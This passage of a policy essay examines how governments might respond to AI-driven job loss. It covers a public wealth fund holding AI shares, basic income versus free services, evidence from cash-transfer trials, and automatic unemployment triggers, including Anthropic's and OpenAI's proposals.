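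This uncertainty matters less for a levy paid in shares than for one paid in cash, because the government can take half of a company without valuing it, and the company cannot reduce what it owes by understating its worth. Valuation matters later, when the fund pays out 5% of its value. For companies whose shares don't trade on a stock exchange, the Treasury would use the latest transaction, an appraisal or another reasonable method. If it valued them too highly, the fund could owe more than it had in cash.

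The fund may be short of cash anyway. Technology companies tend to reinvest their profits, and Cameron points out that their dividends are typically about a tenth of the 5% Sanders promises. At 0.5%, a $7 trillion fund would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 per person. The bill does not allow payouts that would require selling shares. Roll Call reports that Sanders expects dividends to provide the money but acknowledges that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

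Cameron concludes that the government can use the shares to influence companies or to raise money, but cannot keep doing both. That is true in the long run, but the government could do both for the first decade or so. If the law allowed it, the fund could sell 5% of its shares a year and still have almost half of them after 14 years. If share prices rose by 20% a year, the remaining shares would be worth about six times as much as the original holding, though the fund would lose votes with every sale. With half the votes, it could also press companies to pay larger dividends, which would leave them less to invest.

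A less obvious problem is that the bill's rule for new shares can make a company's private owners lose money on a good project. Whenever a covered company issues shares to investors or employees, it must give the fund an equal number. For example, a company worth $200 billion, half of it owned by the fund, might sell shares to raise $10 billion for a data centre that will add $15 billion to its value. The company would then be worth $215 billion, and the fund and private shareholders would each hold $107.5 billion. The new investors need $10 billion of the private half to break even, which leaves the original private owners with $97.5 billion, down from $100 billion.

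They would gain only from projects worth more than twice their cost. A company can avoid this problem by borrowing or investing its profits, because the fund then bears half the cost. Young companies that depend on selling shares would suffer most. Congress could fix this by letting the fund buy its half of each new issue at the price other investors pay.

### A fund that owns one industry

Norway used its oil and gas revenue to buy shares in thousands of companies around the world, whereas a fund that held mainly AI shares would depend on one industry. If the fund paid for health care or housing and the AI companies lost half their value, the government would have to cut those services or find the money elsewhere.

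Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear any losses, not the federal government. The government would pay nothing for its shares, so it would lose no purchase money. But it would own half of every company, so the public would bear half of any fall in value.

A better reply comes from the insurance argument. People need the payout most if AI succeeds and replaces their work, so some concentration in AI is desirable. A diversified fund would pay more than a concentrated one when AI disappoints and wages hold up, but possibly less when wages fall.

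Owning AI shares protects people only if the shares do well when wages do badly. Competition could keep AI profits low while workers lost their wages, as in Jackson and Kanik's model. The profits could also go to the owners of robots, energy or land, or to foreign companies. And a crash in AI shares could cause a recession, reducing wages and payouts together. Sanders's bill reduces some of these risks by including chips and robots as well as AI models, and by counting some companies that move abroad as American. A fund that also held shares in other industries and countries would protect people better, because it is uncertain where the profits will go.

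### The state as owner and regulator

The bill directs the fund's representatives to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this conflicts with the company's financial interests. Those aims will often conflict, and a future commission could use them to justify almost any instruction. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, argues that representatives with the same agenda on every company's board could make rivals behave alike. For this reason, US law restricts people from serving as directors of competing companies. The bill prohibits the commission from coordinating competitors, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the representatives have the same goals.

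The commission's fixed terms, limits on party membership and published voting records would help a little. Norway's approach is safer, because a fund with no more than 10% of the votes in a company cannot run it. Shares with no votes would be safer still. But either would give up the public's ability to block harmful decisions, which is what Sanders most wants from the bill. Ordinary regulation can also block such decisions, even at companies in which the public owns no shares.

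Owning shares in AI companies could make the government less willing to regulate them. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that the government would have an incentive to keep the companies from ever failing. Zuckerman suspects that the companies might welcome a public stake as protection against regulation and competition. The bill prohibits the fund from bailing out a failing company, but Congress could still rescue one with other money.

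A public wealth fund that owns AI shares could give the government a large incentive to avoid safety laws that lower their value. If a new safety law reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and the promised payout would fall by about $100 per person a year. Governments already have a weaker form of this conflict because they tax company profits, but a fund that owned half the industry would make it much stronger. Separating the fund from the regulator would help because the officials who write safety rules would not be responsible for the fund's returns. Giving the shares directly to citizens would end government ownership, but it would also give every voter a reason to oppose the safety law.

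## Basic income, free public services and paid work

A government can use money from taxes or a public fund to support people in three main ways. It can pay everyone the same amount of cash, as with a universal basic income (UBI). It can provide universal basic services, such as health care, education, housing and transport, free to everyone who needs them. Or it can tie the money to work by topping up wages, offering public jobs or requiring recipients to do something useful.

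Suppose ten people have a combined income of 1,000 a year. One owner receives 700 from capital, six workers earn 50 each, and three people have no job. The government taxes the owner 200, a fifth of all income, and spends it in one of these ways.

| How the government spends 200 | Owner | Each worker | Each person without a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cash | 520 | 70 | 20 |
| Free services costing 20 a head | 500 plus services | 50 plus services | Services only |
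| Wage subsidy | 500 | 83 | 0 |

The wage subsidy helps workers the most but gives nothing to people with no income. Growiec and colleagues likewise find that a capital tax reduces inequality less if the revenue goes to a labour subsidy instead of a UBI. The subsidy also seems to make less sense as wages fall. If the six workers earned only 10 each, the same 200 would add more than 3 for every 1 they earned, and the job would be little more than a condition for receiving public money.

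At present, benefits targeted at poor people help them more per dollar than cash for everyone. Korinek and Juelfs (2022) note in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* that paying every American $1,000 a month would have used almost all federal revenue. But there would be little point in targeting benefits if most people needed support. Income tests would also be harder to run if more income came from capital, which is harder to observe than wages.

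### What the payment grows with

If a payment starts at 10% of average income and stays fixed while average income grows by 15% a year, after ten years it is worth about 2.5% of average income (10%/1.15¹⁰). At 2% growth it would still be worth about 8%. A rule for raising the payment hardly matters over a decade of ordinary growth, but it matters more than the starting amount when growth is very fast.

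Governments usually link pensions and benefits to prices or wages. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) shows that, relative to output, price-linked payments shrink as the economy grows and wage-linked payments shrink as labour's share of income falls. The table below follows a payment that starts at 10 when average income is 100. It assumes ten years of 15% growth, stable consumer prices, an unchanged number of workers and a fall in labour's share from 60% to 30%. The last column shows the tax rate on capital income that would fund the payment, which starts at 25% in every row.

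| Payment linked to | Payment after ten years | Share of average income | Tax on capital income needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 10 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Wages | 20 | 5% | 7% |
| Output | 40 | 10% | 14% |
| Capital income | 71 | 17.5% | 25% |

Only the link to capital income keeps the owners' tax rate at its starting level. Under the other links, owners get a large tax cut without a vote in any legislature. But profits fluctuate much more than output, so a payment linked to capital income would be less stable. A government could smooth the payment by using a five-year average, though it would then lag behind capital income in a boom.

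A payment linked to a price index keeps pace with prices on average, but it can fall behind rent, because the index combines things that get cheaper with things that don't. If average income and rents both rise fourfold while everything else becomes 80% cheaper, an index that gives housing a weight of one-third rises by 47%. Somebody who received $1,000 a month and spent half of it on rent would then receive $1,467 but owe $2,000 in rent. A payment linked to average income would rise to $4,000, enough to cover the rent and the rest of their old shopping, which would now cost $100.

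### Where services do better than cash

Ruan lists things that could stay scarce after AGI, including land, energy, care, human attention and positional goods. A positional good is one whose value depends on other people not having it, such as the best address in town.

Cash payments cannot increase a fixed supply. If a city has 90 homes for 100 families and nobody can build more, an equal payment to every family still leaves ten without a home. Rents rise until the ten families least able to pay give up, and landlords collect part of the payment. With public housing, the government could allocate homes by need, although it would have no more land. Allowing taller buildings may help more than any transfer.

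The case for free services is stronger in health care because people's needs differ so much. If one person in a hundred needs treatment costing $100,000 this year, free care costs $1,000 per person. Giving everyone $1,000 costs the same but leaves the sick person $99,000 short. Insurance could close the gap, but only if insurers accept people who are already ill and charge them the ordinary price. Korinek and Juelfs point out in a footnote that services such as health care and education are by nature fitted to each recipient's needs.

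A right to a service, such as an operation, also needs no adjustment when the price rises, whereas a cash payment has to increase to buy the same thing. But governments can let waiting lists grow or quality slip, and voters may be slower to notice that than a smaller cheque.

Cash is better than free services for things that are plentiful and that people want in different amounts. Free childcare is worth nothing to somebody without children, and a large public tutoring or diagnosis service adds little if AI makes both almost free. Free services are therefore justified mainly where need is very uneven or the market cannot expand supply.

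Neither cash nor services can give everyone a high position relative to others. Only a tenth of people can live in the most desirable tenth of neighbourhoods, and who lives there depends on how their income compares with other people's. This is another reason to link a basic income to output instead of prices.

### What the cash trials found

OpenResearch, a non-profit associated with Sam Altman, ran the largest recent American trial. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial's effects on work. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) does the same for a German trial that a charity funded with private donations. Finland's government ran a trial in 2017 and 2018 and made participation compulsory, so enthusiasts could not opt in. *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* (Salokangas, Sirniö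 and colleagues) re-examines the Finnish results using national registers.

| | United States | Germany | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 people aged 21–40 with low household incomes | 107 people aged 21–40, living alone on modest incomes | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25–58 |
| Comparison group | 2,000 people who received $50 a month | 1,580 people | About 173,000 people |
| Payment | $1,000 a month for three years | €1,200 a month for three years | €560 a month for two years, in place of unemployment benefit |
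| Work | Participation down 4.1 percentage points, 1–2 fewer hours a week | No change in employment, 1.3 fewer hours a week | No clear change |
| Wellbeing | Better in the first year only | Better throughout and 18 months afterwards | Better mental health, which mostly faded after the trial |

In the American trial, household income apart from the payment fell by about 28 cents for every dollar received, partly because partners also worked less. People used the extra time mainly for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in any aspect of job quality and no significant rise in the number of people completing degrees.

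The German result may be consistent with the American one, although it sounds different. With only 107 recipients, Bernhard and colleagues can rule out a change in employment of more than five percentage points in either direction, but not a fall of 4.1 points like the American one. Hours fell by about the same amount in both countries. Shorter hours cost the German government roughly €90 a month per recipient in lost taxes and contributions, or 7.5% of the payment, though that estimate is also too imprecise to exclude zero.

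The two trials had different effects on wellbeing. In *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) find that the German payments raised life satisfaction by 0.43 standard deviations, mental health by 0.31 and sense of purpose by 0.25. A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ. On average, about 91% of the combined improvement remained in the two surveys after the payments stopped. Recipients had saved around a third of the money, given away 7–8%, slept more and spent more time with friends. In the American trial, any gain had disappeared by the second year.

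Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the German recipients gained more because they lived alone and controlled all the money, while the American payment went into households averaging three people. Germany also has near-universal health insurance. Futurism quotes OpenResearch's view that cash alone cannot deal with chronic illness, a lack of childcare or expensive housing. If so, cash works best where public services already cover those needs. But the trials differ in too many ways to test either explanation.

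Finland's experiment mainly tested whether people would work more if they could keep a €560 payment after finding a job. The payment replaced a benefit of similar size, so it made no difference to disposable income while a person was unemployed, as *Design and Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* (Hämäläinen and Verho) points out. The stronger incentive to work had no detectable effect on employment in the first year. In the second year, recipients worked 6.6 days more than the comparison group, close to the six days reported in the official evaluation, *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* (Kangas and others). But the government had just tightened the job-search rules for the comparison group alone, so nobody can tell which change was responsible.

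The health results from Finland are more encouraging. *Health effects of cash transfers* (Hämäläinen, Simanainen and Verho, 2025) finds that recipients' use of psychiatric drugs fell by 8–11%. *Partial basic income has positive and no heterogenous effects on mental health* (Hiilamo and Oberndorfer, 2025) finds that poor mental health was eight percentage points less common among recipients. Hämäläinen and colleagues think the extra income was the main cause. Freedom from the job centre's conditions is a less likely explanation, because most participants kept claiming other unemployment benefits and so remained subject to them.

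### Why the trials say little about an economy without jobs

All three trials took place in economies where most adults worked. Recipients knew that the money would stop after two or three years and that they would then need a job, which gave them a strong reason not to leave one. The American payment added about 40% to household income, and the German one between 46% and 110%. Nobody in the trials had to live on a basic income permanently with no prospect of earning more.

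The trials were also too small to change wages, rents or taxes. The German one had 107 recipients in a country of over 80 million. *Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium* (2026) therefore uses a mathematical model. In a real UBI, people's decisions about how much to work change the total income available to share, while in a trial the money comes from outside. Korinek and Juelfs identify an opposing effect, which is that if a national payment lets people work less, labour becomes scarcer and employers have to pay more or offer better conditions. Workers would then gain more than the payment, and no trial of a few thousand people could detect this extra gain.

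Basic income trials have concentrated on whether people stop working, which matters less for output as machines do more of the work. In the American trial, earnings and hours fell by roughly 5%. If the same happened everywhere, output would fall by about 3% if labour earned 60% of national income, but by only about 0.5% if labour earned 10%. The best evidence on UBI therefore concerns reduced work, the objection that full automation would weaken most. There is almost no evidence on how people live when nobody needs their work.

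### When to tie payments to work

Korinek and Juelfs ask who should work in an ideal economy that values everyone's welfare equally. As machines produce more, the best plan lets people stop working, starting with those who produce least and enjoy their work least. These people lose as much leisure as anyone else when they work, but society gains less from it. Many welfare systems do the opposite and push people with the lowest earning power into jobs.

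It does not follow that everyone should stop. Some people like the company, structure or meaning of their job enough to do it for very little pay, and an unconditional income allows them to. A government has reason to encourage work only if people overlook some of its benefits when deciding. In Korinek and Juelfs's model, the best subsidy for an extra hour of work is

s = (E + B − P) / u′(c)

E is the benefit to other people that the market does not pay for, such as social stability. B is the non-monetary benefit the worker actually gets, and P is the benefit the worker expects. Dividing by u′(c), which is how much the worker values one more dollar, expresses the result in dollars.

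For example, suppose one person's day of work gives others benefits worth $20. It also gives the worker a routine worth $50, but the worker expects it to be worth only $35. The right subsidy is 20 + 50 − 35, or $35 a day. If the worker judged the routine correctly, the subsidy would fall to $20, however much they valued it. If the work crowded the roads, or raised one person's status by lowering someone else's, E could be negative, and the right policy would be a tax.

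As society gets richer, an extra dollar is worth less to people (u′(c) falls), so the same overlooked benefit justifies a larger subsidy. If utility is logarithmic, quadrupling consumption quadruples the subsidy. A cheaper way to provide the same benefits could remove the case for a subsidy, and Korinek and Juelfs expect society to find one in the long run. They also doubt that voters could agree on what the overlooked benefits are, and worry that some people would impose their own view of a good life on others.

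The gap in their argument is that a person who would gladly work for nothing still needs an employer, and supervising that person could cost more than they produce. Companies may also automate jobs that greatly benefit people outside the company. Korinek and Juelfs mention one remedy, requiring companies to employ a certain number of people for every million dollars of profit or pay a penalty. Companies would then compete to offer jobs that people enjoy, because those would be the cheapest to fill.

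### Purpose and standing

Many people think that no payment can replace a job. In a US poll, 67% said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), Chan, Bales and colleagues at the AI developer Google DeepMind review the evidence on people who already live without ordinary employment. They conclude that a universal basic income would be valuable but far from sufficient.

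Losing a job does serious harm. When Danish plants closed, the workers who lost their jobs were 79% more likely to die in that year, and still 11% more likely 20 years later, despite Denmark's generous welfare state. Unemployed people are about as cheerful from day to day as people with jobs, since much work is unpleasant, but they are much less satisfied with their lives. Lack of money explains only part of this. In an Australian study of unemployed people, financial strain best predicted wellbeing, but status, a structured day and a shared purpose also mattered.

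People with plenty of money also tend to keep working. In American and Swedish studies, between 85% and 89% of lottery winners kept working, including in one study where the average prize was $7.2 million. Many took longer holidays or cut their hours instead of quitting.

Over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, although they have lost the routine and colleagues that came with a job, just as people who are laid off do. The 20–30% who feel they were forced to retire do much worse. Chan and colleagues conclude that having a choice about whether to work matters more than work itself.

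Social expectations also affect how people feel about being out of work. A German study followed unemployed people who reached retirement age and became officially retired. Their income and daily routine hardly changed, but their life satisfaction rose significantly. In a wider European study, depression fell by 23% when people passed the early retirement age. Unemployment hurts less when a person's partner or neighbours are out of work too.

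This suggests that much of the harm comes from being without a job in a society that expects people to have one. Korinek and Juelfs draw on similar evidence in proposing that governments present the end of work as a well-earned retirement for humanity. That message might succeed if everybody stopped working at once. But in Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, about 12% of the workforce is unemployed and everyone else still works, so people would probably still be expected to have jobs. Korinek and Juelfs think it could take a generation for people to accept a life without work.

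The evidence on unemployment mostly does not justify making income conditional on work. Unemployed people by definition already want a job, so a work requirement would give them nothing that a job offer would not. The case for a requirement would have to rest on people who choose to stop working and are worse off for it. Voluntary retirees are generally content, but studies that compare countries' retirement rules find that early retirement damages memory and other mental abilities, which people may well fail to foresee. Volunteering, however, gives older people some of the same benefits as a job, in some studies from as little as one or two hours a week, so the harm from early retirement is a weak argument for requiring full-time work.

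The evidence for offering public jobs alongside an unconditional income is much stronger than the evidence for requiring people to take them. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men on environmental projects during the Great Depression, lengthened participants' lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%. The increase in earnings depended on other jobs being available later, but the increase in lifespan might not have depended on this.

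The Gulf states have also provided public jobs on a very large scale, and in 2001 most of them employed over 60% of their working citizens. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private ones, which is unsurprising given their higher pay, greater security and lighter workloads. But the Gulf states relied on oil money to fund these jobs. When the price of oil collapsed in 2014, people who had planned their lives around a government post had few alternatives. Governments cut subsidies on necessities and often repressed citizens who objected.

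## Support that starts automatically when jobs disappear

A basic income or a public job helps nobody until a legislature creates it, and legislatures tend to act late. Competition from Chinese imports eliminated between 1.5 and 2 million manufacturing jobs in the United States between 2000 and 2007. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner note in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) that much of the policy debate came only after the consequences had become entrenched. Collecting and analysing data takes time, and then politicians have to agree on what to do.

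The delay would matter much more if AI replaced people quickly. The US labour force is about 170 million. If AI displaced 5% of it each year, a law that took two years to pass and implement would take effect after 17 million people had lost their jobs. A government can avoid much of that wait by passing the law in advance and tying the start of payments to a published statistic.

### The parts of a trigger rule

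A law of this kind has to name an indicator, a threshold, a benefit, a source of money and a rule for stopping. The US has had one since 1970. Laid-off Americans generally receive about half their former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, and the Extended Benefits programme adds more weeks in states with high unemployment. Its basic rule works like this:

- The indicator is the insured unemployment rate, meaning the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits, averaged over 13 weeks.
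- The threshold is 5%, and the rate must also be at least a fifth higher than its average in the same weeks of the previous two years.
- The benefit is up to 13 more weeks of payments for people who have used up their regular ones.
- The federal government and the state normally pay half each.
- The extra weeks stop when the state no longer meets both conditions.

This rule works badly when people stay unemployed for a long time. People who run out of regular benefits are no longer counted in the insured rate, so the rate can fall even if nobody has found a job. The rule also compares the rate with earlier years. If a state's insured rate jumps from 3% to 5.5% and stays there, the state passes the test for two years and fails it in the third, because 5.5% is no longer higher than before. In December 2010, when this was about to happen across the country, Congress temporarily allowed states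 to look back three years instead of two.

A single threshold also creates a cliff. Under a bill that Senate Democrats introduced in October 2026, benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Somebody could then get or miss months of extra support because of a tenth of a percentage point. A sliding scale would make the change more gradual. The House bill that would tax AI tokens uses one for funding, with a tax rate that rises with unemployment so that a public jobs programme can grow as more people need it (Representative Casar, 2026, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*).

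Sliding scales can still react late. Florida pays 12 weeks of benefits when state unemployment is 5% or lower and adds a week for every half a percentage point above that, up to 23 weeks. But it sets the number once a year, using data from the previous summer. When unemployment soared in spring 2020, the state's own benefit stayed at 12 weeks until January 2021.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026), the most detailed plan from an AI company, matches policies to three levels of US unemployment.

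| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that move workers into new roles |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, targeted help for hard-hit industries, monthly payments to people who have exhausted their benefits or cannot find a first job |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Longer and broader income support, more public spending on human-facing work, possibly a basic income, a public wealth fund and new taxes |

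The investment accounts come first because they need time to grow. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would not cushion anyone who lost a job soon. In Tier 3, unemployment benefits would gradually move from being based on former wages towards the same amount for everybody, since it is hard to justify paying one person twice as much as another for years because of a job that no longer exists.

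Anthropic also distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in the demand for labour, and warns that some early measures could do harm if the fall lasts. A tax credit for keeping workers, for example, strengthens the link between income and employment when society may need to loosen it. Anthropic would therefore phase out some Tier 1 and Tier 2 measures as conditions approached Tier 3.

Only the extension of unemployment insurance would start automatically. The rest is a plan for legislators to follow, and if Congress has to pass it when unemployment reaches 10%, support will again be delayed. The Tier 3 threshold is also vague. US unemployment peaked at 14.8% in April 2020 and at about 25% in 1933, a difference of about 17 million people in today's labour force. Even in Anthropic's own extreme scenario for 2030, unemployment is only 11.9%.

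Anthropic sells the technology that would displace workers, so its choice of policies deserves some suspicion. It says it is willing to pay its "fair share" but does not yet advocate any particular tax. Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on AI economics and has received a grant from OpenAI, observes in its newsletter *Brief #14* that the government would end up paying for the damage. It suggests judging Anthropic's sincerity by whether the company gives the public shares when it joins the stock market, which Anthropic has not promised to do. However, the framework supports government limits on the pace of displacement at Tier 2 levels, which could cost Anthropic a great deal.

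### OpenAI's adaptive safety net

*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published by OpenAI in April 2026, proposes an "adaptive safety net". According to OpenAI's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, the government would first make sure that existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance and food assistance, work properly for large numbers of people. It would then define extra support, including cash, training and wage insurance, that expands when disruption from AI passes "defined thresholds". Quartz reports that the support would expand without new legislation each time and wind down as the indicators recovered.

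OpenAI's summary doesn't specify an indicator or a number, which are the hardest parts of the rule. The plan for winding down support also assumes that workers are better off when the indicators improve, but unemployment can fall because people stop looking for work as well as because they find jobs.

Deciding which job losses count is also difficult. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to OpenAI's idea of helping workers hit by "industry-specific displacement", comparing it to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that helped only people who lost their jobs because of international trade. Proving that AI caused a layoff could be even harder than proving that trade did, since a company may adopt AI, lose customers and reorganise in the same year. Unemployment insurance avoids the problem because workers can qualify whatever the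 reason for the layoff.

Another approach is to pay out after broad changes in an occupation. In August 2026, OpenAI funded the Progressive Policy Institute to design insurance of this kind, called "livelihood insurance". OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) also lists a commission that will connect indicators of disruption to prepared policies. Results are due in 2027. The programme's 14 projects share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models, which is tiny compared with the company's valuation.

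OpenAI has the same conflict of interest as Anthropic, and partly admits it. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* quotes OpenAI's warning that the gains could "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI". A safety net that costs nothing until people lose their jobs is easy for an AI company to support because it doesn't slow sales in the meantime, though that doesn't make it a bad policy.

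### Four scenarios for the federal budget

Dynan and colleagues, who have no AI products to sell, add four scenarios for AI's effects to official US projections for the next 30 years. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. Productivity in the table means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Federal debt after 30 years |
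|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | +16% | 136% of GDP |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth | +16% | 126% |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth | +16% | 126% |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | +35% | 126% |

Without these effects, debt would rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175%. Growth from AI helps the budget, but less than it first appears to. It raises tax revenue very little relative to GDP. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 percentage points of improvement come from spending on benefits and public services growing more slowly than GDP, which Congress has usually not allowed for long.

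The last scenario has twice as much extra growth as the previous one, but debt is no lower. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the new capital income would be taxed at about 15%, compared with the average of 25.9% that the richest fifth pay on all their income. If the gains went to workers in that group as well as to capital owners, debt would fall below its present level. A trigger law that relies on economic growth for funding could therefore run short of money in the case it was written for, unless it also raises taxes on capital or AI.

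These scenarios are slow by the standards of an intelligence explosion. GDP takes 30 years to grow by the 35% in the last row, while in Anthropic's extreme scenario it grows by 32% by 2030. Dynan and colleagues warn that faster change would be more disruptive. They think it is reasonable to start some programmes small now, because expanding a programme is easier than creating one. Waiting for proof that income is shifting to capital would also give capital's owners time to entrench themselves. They also suggest writing triggers into law. Persistent high unemployment could trigger help for displaced workers, and a high capital share of income could trigger public purchases of company shares.

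### Wage insurance and retraining

People who lose a job to technology often find another that pays less. When telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, the operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations ten years later or to have stopped working. Unemployment insurance ends when somebody takes a new job, even a much worse one, but wage insurance makes up part of the difference in pay. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers aged 50 and over could receive half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years. Somebody whose pay fell from $45,000 to $35,000 could receive $5,000 a year.

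American evidence on wage insurance is encouraging. Dynan and colleagues cite research by Hyman, Kovak and Leive, who found that eligibility substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run. According to Anthropic, the scheme paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher taxes. Long-run earnings were not noticeably different, which eases a common worry that workers will settle for bad jobs. Results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The scheme can also seem unfair, since two people doing the same job for the same wage receive different amounts if one of them used to earn more.

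Retraining has a weaker record. Traditional government programmes have had mixed results, while shorter courses that screen applicants, teach skills for a specific industry and work with its employers have produced substantial and lasting gains. Training under Trade Adjustment Assistance also raised earnings, but the effect on annual earnings faded within ten years, possibly because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. In an intelligence explosion, skills could lose their value before a course ended, so short courses that people can repeat seem safer. Neither these courses nor wage insurance can help much if there are too few jobs.

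### How triggers and emergency payments have performed

When unemployment rose in 2008, Congress still had to legislate despite the trigger written in 1970. It passed a separate emergency extension that June, then amended and renewed it repeatedly until people in the worst-hit states could receive benefits for 99 weeks. The programme lapsed for seven weeks in 2010 while senators argued. It ended in December 2013, when unemployment was 6.7% and over a million people were still receiving payments.

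Economists disagree about how much those extensions discouraged work. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues (2019), whom Anthropic cites, compared states that received different extensions because of errors in the first estimates of their unemployment rates. They found that extending benefits from 26 to 99 weeks raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. Hagedorn and colleagues, however, estimated that ending the programme created 1.8 million jobs in 2014. Even the higher estimate would matter less in an economy short of jobs, because people who searched harder would mostly take jobs that others would otherwise have found.

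In 2020, Congress acted faster than most triggers would have. It passed large emergency payments on 27 March, when the latest published unemployment rate was still 3.5%. A rule requiring a three-month average of 8.5% would have started payments in early June. But governments had just ordered businesses to close, so few people disputed the cause or the scale of the losses. AI may displace workers gradually enough at first that people argue about both.

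Paying the money took longer than passing the law. The Treasury could use tax records, so it began depositing payments of $1,200 in mid-April, but some states took months to process unemployment claims on old computers. Those computers could not easily calculate a different supplement for each worker, so Congress added a flat $600 a week for everybody. About three-quarters of eligible workers could then receive more than their old wage. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later estimated that $100–135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits, or 11–15% of the total, was lost to fraud. For this reason, Anthropic puts new payment systems ahead of any new benefit.

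Lower thresholds save time but cause more false alarms. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending cash to households when the three-month average of unemployment rises half a percentage point above its low of the past year. That rule would have started payments in March 2008, a year before unemployment reached 8.5%. It would also have started them in the summer of 2024, when no recession followed. At the 0.7% of GDP that Sahm proposed, that false alarm would have cost about $200 billion. A false alarm costs far less if it only lengthens unemployment benefits, because few people are out of work for long when the economy is healthy. So it makes sense to set a low threshold for benefits that only unemployed people can claim and a higher one for cash that goes to everyone.

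Germany applies its trigger to individual companies. Under its short-time work scheme, an employer normally qualifies when at least a third of the staff lose more than a tenth of their pay because there is too little work. The company cuts hours instead of jobs, and the state replaces 60% of the lost take-home pay, or 67% for parents. Output fell by more than 5% in 2009, yet unemployment barely rose. In April 2020 the scheme covered about six million people.

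*Does Short-Time Work Save Jobs?* (Balleer, Gehrke and colleagues, 2016) separated the effect of Germany's standing short-time work rule from the effect of changes politicians made to it during recessions. The standing rule saved jobs at low cost, while the changes had no effect. This is good evidence for writing rules in advance, since employers can rely on support they already know about. But German law requires the shortage of work to be temporary, and if AI has permanently taken over a task, paying people to wait for its return only postpones the layoff.

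When a trigger starts payments automatically, opponents need a majority to stop them, instead of supporters needing one to start them. Later politicians can still end the support early. In the summer of 2021, about half of US states stopped the federal pandemic benefits months before they were due to end.

### When nobody is laid off

Companies can cut staff without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. Anthropic reports that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Suppose a country has 1,000 working-age adults, of whom 760 have jobs and 40 are looking for one. Every year 40 workers retire and 40 young people look for their first job. AI then starts doing half of the junior work, so employers hire only 20 of the 40. Output grows by 5% a year and average pay stays the same.

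| | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra layoffs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First jobs filled | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Unemployment if everyone keeps looking | 5% | 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Unemployment if one in four of those not hired keeps looking | 5% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Share of adults in work | 76% | 74% | 72% | 70% |
| Labour share | 60% | 56% | 52% | 48% |

After three years, half of the young people who entered the labour market have no job, but a trigger based on layoffs never activates support. A trigger based on benefit claims does not either, because young people who have never worked cannot normally claim unemployment insurance. Wage insurance and short-time work do not cover them, since they have no previous wage or employer.

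Whether a trigger based on the unemployment rate works depends on whether those people keep looking for work, because official statistics count only job seekers as unemployed. If they all keep looking, the rate passes 8.5% in the second year, but if three in four go back to college or give up, it stays below 8.5% throughout. In that case, Sahm's half-point rule would still start payments by about the end of the first year. If everyone gave up, unemployment would rise by less than 0.2 points a year, which is too slow to trigger even Sahm's rule.

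Something similar happens in Dynan and colleagues' last scenario. The number of workers falls by 6%, but unemployment rises by only two percentage points because most of those no longer working leave the labour force. If unemployment started at 5%, it would reach 7%, well short of Anthropic's second tier. Anthropic proposes payments for people who cannot find a first job, but these would start only at about 10% unemployment and require a documented job search.

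Windfall Trust suggests watching hiring and labour force participation instead. In the example, hiring of young people halves immediately, so it gives the earliest signal. But hiring also falls in every ordinary recession, so it works better as a warning than as a trigger for large payments. The share of adults in work reflects everyone without a job, including those who aren't looking for one. It needs adjusting for age because it falls as populations get older, and it doesn't distinguish people who are out of work by choice. The share of people aged 22 to 34 who are neither working nor studying would come closer to measuring the problem, though it would miss those who study only because they can't find a job.

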